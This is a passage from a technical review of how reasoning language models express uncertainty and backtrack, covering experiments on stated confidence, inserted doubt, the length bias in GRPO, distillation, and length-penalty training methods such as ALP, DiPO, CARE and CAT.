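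Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Claude Opus 5.5 then used a reference solution to find the first error in each faulty attempt, which gave 2,017 errors. When tested on 100 faulty solutions with known errors, it identified the exact step in 85.

At the faulty step, the models' average confidence that they were on track ranged from 95.1 per cent in Qwen to 99.9 per cent in Phi-4. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6 per cent of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1 per cent of matching correct steps, so even its rare drops were a weak sign of an error.

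Theron's measure of discrimination controls for a step's position in the solution. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so step number alone identifies off-track steps with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

This is strong evidence that asking these models for their confidence as a percentage at each step is a poor way to find errors. It is weaker evidence that the models had no internal sign of the errors, because Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted errors in a similar model whose stated confidence barely changed.

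### Acting on written doubt

Theron then changed how much doubt the solutions expressed. For up to 80 errors per model, Theron cut the solution just after the faulty step, replaced both confidence ratings with 10, 50 or 95 per cent, and had the model finish the solution eight times. Another condition kept the original ratings and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the number of the faulty step. Theron also inserted the 10 and 95 per cent ratings after correct steps. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

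| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error: ratings unchanged | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| After an error: 95% rating | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After an error: 10% rating | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| After an error: "Wait" sentence | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| After a correct step: 95% rating | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
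| After a correct step: 10% rating | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

Models corrected errors 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often after a low rating than after a high one. Since the two conditions differ only in the numbers, the models must have responded to the doubt rather than to the interruption. The sentence worked better still, perhaps because it states that there is an error and where it is. Most attempts failed even with the sentence, so these models often can't repair an error when told where it is.

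In a second version of the experiment, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever its on-track rating was below 50 per cent. With a rating of 10 per cent, the models used backtracking words about as often after a correct step as after an error. Llama used them in 91.7 per cent of its continuations after a correct step and 92.3 per cent after an error. The rates were 83.5 per cent in both cases for Phi-4, and 42.0 and 46.7 per cent for Qwen. After correct steps, Llama's solve rate fell from 76.2 to 53.4 per cent.

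### How accurate an error detector must be

Suppose a separate program flags steps that look wrong and inserts a low rating after each. Let π be its precision, the share of flagged steps that really are errors. If doubt gains G points after an error and loses L points after a correct step, the average change per flag is

πG − (1 − π)L

This is positive only if

π > L / (G + L)

For Llama with the plain prompt, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / 23.2, or 56 per cent. If half of 100 flags are right, adding doubt corrects about 5 wrong solutions and makes 6 or 7 correct ones wrong. The table gives the figures for all four models.

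| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: gain after an error | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| Plain prompt: loss after a correct step | 3.5 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| Plain prompt: break-even precision | 36% | 56% | 67% | 45% |
| Told to re-examine: gain after an error | 15.0 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 35.0 |
| Told to re-examine: loss after a correct step | 5.8 | 22.8 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
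| Told to re-examine: break-even precision | 28% | 59% | 81% | 21% |

The 21 per cent figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, since it is based on 25 errors and 18 correct solutions. The loss of 9.1 points could be due to chance.

A detector's precision depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a detector catches 80 per cent of wrong steps and flags 10 per cent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 wrong steps and 90 correct ones, a precision of 47 per cent. With the plain prompt, that is enough to break even with Qwen, just enough with Phi-4, and too low with Llama and Mistral. To break even with Mistral, the detector would have to flag no more than about 4 per cent of correct steps. A detector based on the models' own stated confidence would do little better than picking steps at random, which gives a precision of 10 per cent.

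These thresholds are probably somewhat too low, because they were calculated by comparing doubt with a 95 per cent rating rather than with leaving the solution alone. Compared with unchanged ratings, doubt gains only 7.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral. If the losses stay the same, the break-even precision rises to 64 per cent for Llama and 81 per cent for Mistral. Theron didn't test unchanged ratings after correct steps, so the true losses could differ.

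A detector that checks every step can also raise a false alarm before it reaches an error. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over five correct steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. A false alarm doesn't always ruin a solution. With the plain prompt, the loss from a false alarm was between 3.5 and 18.1 points, so the further loss to expect is nearer 1 to 4 points than the 22.6 points Theron assumes.

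### The case for putting uncertainty into words

Kim and colleagues argue that a model can recover from some errors only if it writes down its doubts. They distinguish procedural steps, which carry out the calculation, from "epistemic verbalization", in which the model states how reliable its reasoning seems. Their formal argument concerns Hₜ, the entropy of the correct answer given everything the model has written by step t.

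They first show that a model's error rate can approach zero only if Hₜ does. They then assume that, after a wrong turn at step k, each further procedural step j supplies at most εⱼ bits of information about the answer, and that all these amounts together are less than the uncertainty that remains. It follows that

Hₜ ≥ Hₖ₋₁ − Σ εⱼ > 0

so more calculation along the wrong path can never settle the answer. Finally, they assume that at each step there is a chance of at least p that written doubt lowers the entropy by at least δ, as long as it is still above a target ε. The expected number of steps to reach the target is then at most

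(H₀ − ε) / (pδ)

where H₀ is the average entropy at the start. If a model starts with 2 bits, the target is 0.1 bits, and doubt removes 0.2 bits with a chance of 5 per cent per step, the bound is 1.9 / 0.01, or 190 steps.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions that calculation stops being informative after a wrong turn and that written doubt remains informative. Theron's results show that doubt can also lead a model away from a right answer.

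Kim and colleagues also hold that a model's assessment has limited influence until the model writes it down. This is doubtful for current language models, which can draw on stored internal results from earlier tokens as well as the words. Cheng and colleagues changed backtracking by altering hidden states, without adding any words of doubt to the trace. Also, a model computes its assessment from the text so far, so writing it down adds no information, strictly speaking, that the text didn't already determine. It may still help the model use that information.

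### Training on solutions without doubt

The experiments in the same paper give more support to the general idea. Masking 13 words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered the performance of the 32B and 14B distilled versions of R1 by 25 and 19 per cent. These losses are larger than those from most other bans, although the models still expressed doubt in other ways. The result fits NoWait's finding that distilled models lose the most performance. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since one of the distilled models has 32 billion parameters.

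To remove doubt more thoroughly, Kim and colleagues changed the training data. They started from LIMO, a set of 800 worked solutions that use "wait" an average of 77 times each. A model then rewrote the solutions, using the originals as hints. The rewrites kept the correct steps but dropped most of the doubt. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME after training on the original solutions or on its own rewrites.

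| Model | Before training | Original solutions | Rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 73.3% | 23.3% |

The fall in the last row, from 24 problems solved to 7 on a 30-problem test, is too large to be chance. But a solution written with the route to the answer already known probably leaves out failed attempts and changes of plan as well as doubt. Models trained on such solutions may lose the habit of searching for a method, and the experiment can't separate that from the loss of uncertain language. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did far worse after training on the solutions that expressed doubt. The researchers attribute this to the model almost never having produced words such as "wait" before that training.

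These results are compatible with NoWait's because a model blocked from using certain words can still reconsider in other words, while training it on solutions that contain no reconsidering can remove the behaviour itself. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, treating "wait" as one sign of expressed uncertainty rather than as important in itself.

### Whether reasoning models respond the same way

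Theron's models had no training in long reasoning, and reasoning models seem better at noticing errors. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a 7B version of OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning. They gave it either a series of correct steps or the same steps with one arithmetic error inserted. The word "wait" appeared in the next two sentences 73.7 per cent of the time after an error and 25.4 per cent of the time after correct steps. If the underlying signal follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82.

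The comparison with Theron's 0.50 to 0.56 makes the reasoning model look better than it should, because an arithmetic slip that someone else inserted is probably easier to notice than an error that seemed plausible when the model made it. The two studies also measure different things, since a model might write "wait" after an error and still state 95 per cent confidence if asked.

A "wait" from this model is still an unreliable sign of an error. If one step in ten were wrong, only about 24 per cent of its "waits" would follow an error. That is below nearly all of Theron's break-even points, but those points probably don't apply to reasoning models. When a reasoning model rechecks an answer it has already proposed, it usually returns to the same one, so an unnecessary recheck should mainly just use extra tokens. This would explain why accuracy on mathematics didn't clearly change when Wang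 and colleagues banned so many expressions of doubt.

Reasoning models may also respond less to doubt that someone else writes into the trace than to their own. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, hedged sentences lowered commitment less than steering did. A direct test would insert doubt after both right and wrong steps in a reasoning model's own traces and follow each trace to its final answer.

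## How training shapes length and backtracking

The usual reward for a reasoning model depends only on its final answer, so training doesn't penalize the model for checking an answer it is already confident in. The traces used for imitation training record where another model backtracked, but not why. Newer methods shorten traces by penalizing length, but their tests don't show whether models learn to act on their own uncertainty or just to recognize types of problem.

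### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of length. A check takes 300 tokens, corrects half of all errors and never makes a right answer wrong. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the check raises its expected reward by 0.2. If the chance is 99 per cent, the check still raises it by 0.005, so the best policy is to check every time, however sure the model is.

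Now suppose each check reduces the reward by 0.01. The check is still worth making at 60 per cent but not at 99, so a model that can tell the two cases apart gets more reward than one that always checks. Training with such a penalty therefore favors linking checking to uncertainty. The length limit during training penalizes checking indirectly, because a trace that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. A check can also lose reward by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

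### The length effect in GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the early version of R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning, wrote longer responses as training went on. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth may instead come from the formula used in GRPO, the model's training method.

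GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and gives response i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward. It then divides the score by the length of the response, so each token receives Aᵢ / |oᵢ|, where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens. If two of four responses are right, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. A wrong response of 100 tokens then gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001, a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages short wrong responses more strongly than long ones, and wrong responses can drift towards greater length. Among right responses the effect is reversed, and the short ones get the stronger push.

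This could link length with error even in a model that never responds to its own uncertainty. But it is probably not the main cause of the link, since Devic and colleagues found that length predicted errors equally well in a model trained without the division.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off they kept getting longer only under GRPO. Wrong responses on the test sets were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Dr. GRPO drops this step too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

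The problem also occurs in implementations of PPO, an older method. PPO's formula has no such division, but all five open-source versions the researchers examined included it in their code.

Later methods remove the effect in different ways:

- Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of these methods, notes that this makes the training updates noisier.
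- DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this creates another bias when right and wrong responses differ in length. If two right responses have 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones have 3,000, the wrong ones supply 75 per cent of the tokens and dominate the update.
- GSPO, which works with the probability of a whole response, keeps the original bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a corrected version.

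According to the last of these papers, the bias is fairly unimportant in GRPO itself, because right and wrong responses roughly balance within an update, but more serious in GSPO. The paper also describes how the bias shortens responses when most are right, because the push towards short right answers dominates, and lengthens them when most are wrong. If a model learned these tendencies separately for easy and hard kinds of problem, its traces would be longer on hard problems whether or not it was unsure of its answers.

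### What the base model already contains

Reinforcement learning can only reward backtracking if the model already backtracks sometimes. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's try again". R1-Zero used these phrases more often, but responses with more reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

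Ward and colleagues looked for the origin of backtracking in the hidden states. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracks in 300 traces from the 8B Llama version of R1, then fed the same traces to the base model, Llama 3.1-8B. They averaged the base model's hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction.

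Adding this direction to the reasoning model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither this direction nor one computed from the reasoning model had that effect when added to the base model. The two directions were similar (cosine about 0.74, where 1 means identical), so training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The direction also didn't directly make the words "wait" or "but" more likely, so it probably represents something that leads to backtracking rather than the choice of word.

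That something could be uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test this. In ordinary traces the direction was active almost everywhere, and it didn't reliably indicate where the model would backtrack. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though much less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues suggest that several signals together trigger backtracking, and that this direction is one of them. They studied only one model, which had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

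Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used each reasoning model's hidden states to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determines which vector to add.

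They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If the base model scores 40 per cent and the reasoning model 80, a hybrid that scores 70 has recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Hybrids for four models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 76 per cent on average, with vectors added at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Hybrids for four distilled versions of R1 averaged 11 per cent. Those for the two smallest models recovered almost nothing, and those for the 14B and 32B models recovered 15 to 20 per cent. The hybrid for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, recovered about 20 per cent.

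Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The title of their paper therefore fits only models trained with reinforcement learning. The hybrid also relies heavily on the reasoning model, which processes every token and determines where to intervene. If those choices contain part of the solution, some of the recovered accuracy comes from the reasoning model's ability rather than its timing.

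A model that learns when to backtrack could be learning to do so when it is unsure or after certain kinds of sentence. The hybrid would work in either case. Cheng and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the first possibility, since their confidence direction predicted stopping in the two models trained with reinforcement learning but not in distilled R1.

### Learning to backtrack by imitation

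Distillation trains a model to predict each token of another model's traces. Suppose R1 writes "wait" because it is unsure of a calculation. The student model learns to write "wait" at that point, even if the calculation is easy for it, and to continue without a check wherever R1 was sure. The text doesn't contain R1's uncertainty, so the student has to learn some other cue for when to backtrack. Its own uncertainty might work as that cue, but only to the extent that the two models are unsure in the same places.

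Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied what happens when the training text omits the reason for a choice. They trained two small models on puzzles in which two chains of equations start from the same variable, but only one reaches the target. The example solutions always followed the right chain without explaining how to find it.

As training went on, the models became more confident in their first step, and they were highly confident whether they chose the right chain or the wrong one. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which chain they chose. When the researchers added a sentence to each solution explaining the choice, the smaller model solved 93 per cent of the puzzles on its first attempt and nearly all within eight. Imitation can therefore make a model confident in a choice it has no good basis for, but including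 the reason in the solutions can prevent this.

They then tested distilled versions of R1, which DeepSeek had trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions from DeepSeek-V3 and traces with backtracking from R1. The first word of the trace largely determined which style followed. When the researchers made a trace begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the model backtracked and checked its work, whereas "To" usually led to a short, direct solution. Changing the first word changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20 per cent.

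By default, the models often used the less suitable style. On questions about capital cities, they usually wrote long traces with backtracking, which lowered their accuracy. For example, the 1.5B model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model mentioned Athens, went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki, and finally answered Thessaloniki.

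On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models mostly wrote direct solutions, and starting the response with "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, the 8B model normally mishandled a carry and answered 116. With "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, added 48 and 35 to get 83, checked the result in base 7 and gave the right answer, 146.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model's style depends on irrelevant wording rather than on the problem. That wording is the first word of the model's own trace. Forcing the word changes what follows, but in normal use the model chooses it after reading the question, so the word may still depend on the type of question. The researchers also didn't measure uncertainty. A 1.5B model may be unsure about the capital of Greece, in which case its backtracking would match its uncertainty and still do harm.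 In the base-7 example, the model may have been confident in its mistake and so had no internal reason to check.

### Putting a price on length

If unpenalized checks are part of the problem, the obvious remedy is to penalize each token, but the simplest version can fail. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus a penalty proportional to length. Its responses first got shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. The researchers suspect that the constant pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. Rewarding length instead produced longer traces with more repetition.

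Other methods vary the penalty with the difficulty of the question. One of them, ALP, uses the reward

R = y − β · L · max(acc, 1/G)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length, β sets the overall strength, and acc is the share of the G sampled responses that are right. A question that the model solves in 14 of 16 attempts therefore has seven times the penalty per token of one it solves in 2 of 16.

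In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used ALP and other methods to train many versions of three small models, and the versions differed in response length. Accuracy was often highest at a medium length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best version trained with ALP scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per response, while a version trained without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with over 12,000.

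The most common answer across repeated attempts was right more often in the versions trained to write more. However, a larger share of their attempts gave other answers, so average accuracy did not rise. Training a model to write more can therefore make its answers more varied, which is another way that long traces and answer uncertainty can occur together without the uncertainty causing the length.

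### A penalty based on estimated difficulty

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called DiPO. It scores each training question by how long another model, DeepSeek-V3, took to answer it, with a small addition if the answer was wrong. The scores run from 0.2 for easy questions to 1.8 for hard ones. A right answer earns 1 − λ and a wrong one −0.2 − λ, with

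λ = min(0.5, L / 9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8)

This formula penalizes long correct answers more on hard questions than on easy ones, although the stated aim is to shorten reasoning on easy questions and preserve it on hard ones. For a correct answer of 3,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.33 on the easiest questions and 0.87 on the hardest. The published formula may contain an error, or the method may work for reasons other than the intended one.

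DiPO reduced Qwen3-4B's average response by 67 per cent on GSM8K, 57 per cent on MATH-500 and 20 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy stayed about the same on GSM8K but rose from 87.8 to 92.2 per cent on MATH-500 and from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent on the AIME. However, the tests stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and the model averaged 7,442 on the AIME before DiPO training, so many of its responses were probably cut off. When He and colleagues tested the model without DiPO at a limit of 16,384 tokens, it scored 46.5 per cent. The gain on the AIME therefore seems to come mostly from finishing within the limit.

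Wan and colleagues interpret the larger savings on easy sets as adaptation to difficulty. The limit may also explain part of the difference, because it cut off original AIME responses that would have run longer.

### A penalty that can change direction

He and colleagues developed a method, CARE, that doesn't assume hard questions need more reasoning. It samples 16 responses to a question, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward is

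r = y + d · L / L_max

where L_max is the length limit of 6,144 tokens. The direction d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal. If six of the eight shorter responses are right and only three of the longer ones, d is −1. A right answer of 1,536 tokens then earns 0.75, and one of 3,072 tokens earns 0.5.

The table shows average results on MATH500 and three recent sets of competition problems. The GRPO columns show results from the same training with a reward for correctness alone.

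| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CARE | Tokens before | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 11,586 | 9,049 | 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 57.4% | 11,078 | 7,767 | 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 58.6% | 59.6% | 11,200 | 8,371 | 7,707 |

CARE was the most accurate on average and used the fewest tokens. However, GRPO, which had no explicit length penalty, produced about three quarters or more of the same shortening. A likely reason is the training limit of 6,144 tokens, which was far below the models' usual length on competition problems. A reward that depends only on the answer can thus shorten traces if the token limit is tight enough.

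The direction d is also noisy. If length made no difference and half the responses were right, the shorter and longer halves would still differ in accuracy about 80 per cent of the time by chance. Such errors should partly cancel over many questions. When the researchers recomputed d from 8 of the 16 responses, it matched the original in about 74 per cent of cases where the original wasn't 0.

The case for CARE rests on the finding that response length matters mainly for questions a model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of correct responses and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. The weaker link between length and accuracy on other questions is partly a result of grouping questions by solve rate, because accuracy can't vary much with length on questions a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

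### Training on the model's own confidence

ALP, DiPO and CARE all depend on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, add a measure of the model's own confidence, called self-certainty:

SC = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is 0 when every token is equally likely and rises as the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.51.

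The method trains the model on pairs of responses to the same question. If both are right, it favours the shorter one, and it prefers pairs in which the shorter response is also the more confident. If both are wrong, it favours the longer one, especially when the shorter one was confident. Confidence and length also determine how strongly each pair affects the model. For pairs of right answers, the score used to select them is

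s = (1/L_w − 1/L_l) × (SC_w − SC_l)

where w marks the favoured response and l the other.

For the 7B distilled version of R1, CAT shortened responses by 34 per cent on MATH-500, 23 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 9 per cent on GPQA. Accuracy rose by 2.2, 5.6 and 4.8 points respectively. DAST, a similar method that estimates difficulty from accuracy, also improved all three scores, but by less. On AIME, the two methods differed by 2.2 points, or two of 90 attempts, which is weak evidence that the confidence measure helps.

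CAT comes closer than the other methods to teaching a model to stop when confident, because it compares attempts at the same question. But self-certainty is calculated from next-token probabilities, which also reflect phrasing, so a model could do well in training by writing in a shorter, more predictable style.

### Uncertainty or type of problem

A model can learn to write less on questions that look easy without using its own uncertainty. The clearest example is *Think How to Think*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues trained models to begin with a sentence such as "This is a simple question, let's think quickly". They labelled the training problems by source, with GSM8K's grade-school word problems as easy and MATH's competition problems as hard. The models' responses became more than 70 per cent shorter on easy tasks and 40 per cent shorter on hard ones. A model could do this just by recognising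 which type of problem it has been given.

ALP and DiPO give every attempt at a question the same difficulty score, and CARE gives every attempt the same direction. None of them directly rewards a model for writing more on attempts where it is less sure. A length penalty could still have that effect, since a model that stops when confident and continues when unsure makes better use of its tokens.

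Testing the methods on new subjects doesn't settle which of these the models learn. Training with DiPO on mathematics alone cut responses by 49 per cent on GPQA and 61 per cent on MMLU, but a general tendency to write less would also carry over to new subjects. A better test would check whether, across attempts at the same question, thinking length follows answer uncertainty more closely after training than before. Researchers could also repeat Cheng and colleagues' steering experiment on the trained model. If training had made the model's stopping depend more on its confidence, the same change in confidence should affect when it stops more than it did before training.

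### Effort settings and hidden traces

Many commercial reasoning models have an effort setting, which the customer chooses before the model reads the question. A higher setting generally produces longer traces, so part of a trace's length reflects the customer's choice rather than the model's state. Any comparison of length with uncertainty has to hold this setting fixed.

Providers often show only a summary of the trace, or none of it. If they report the number of thinking tokens, outsiders can still ask each question many times and check whether questions with more varied answers get longer traces. They can also check whether attempts that end in an unusual answer run longer than other attempts at the same question.

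When a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, outsiders can't reliably count backtracks, because the summary may leave out rechecks that confirmed an answer. Without the full trace, they can't cut the reasoning at a chosen point and force an answer, and without the hidden states, they can't train a probe or steer the model. Only the company can test whether the model backtracks when its confidence is low, or whether changing its confidence changes how long it thinks.
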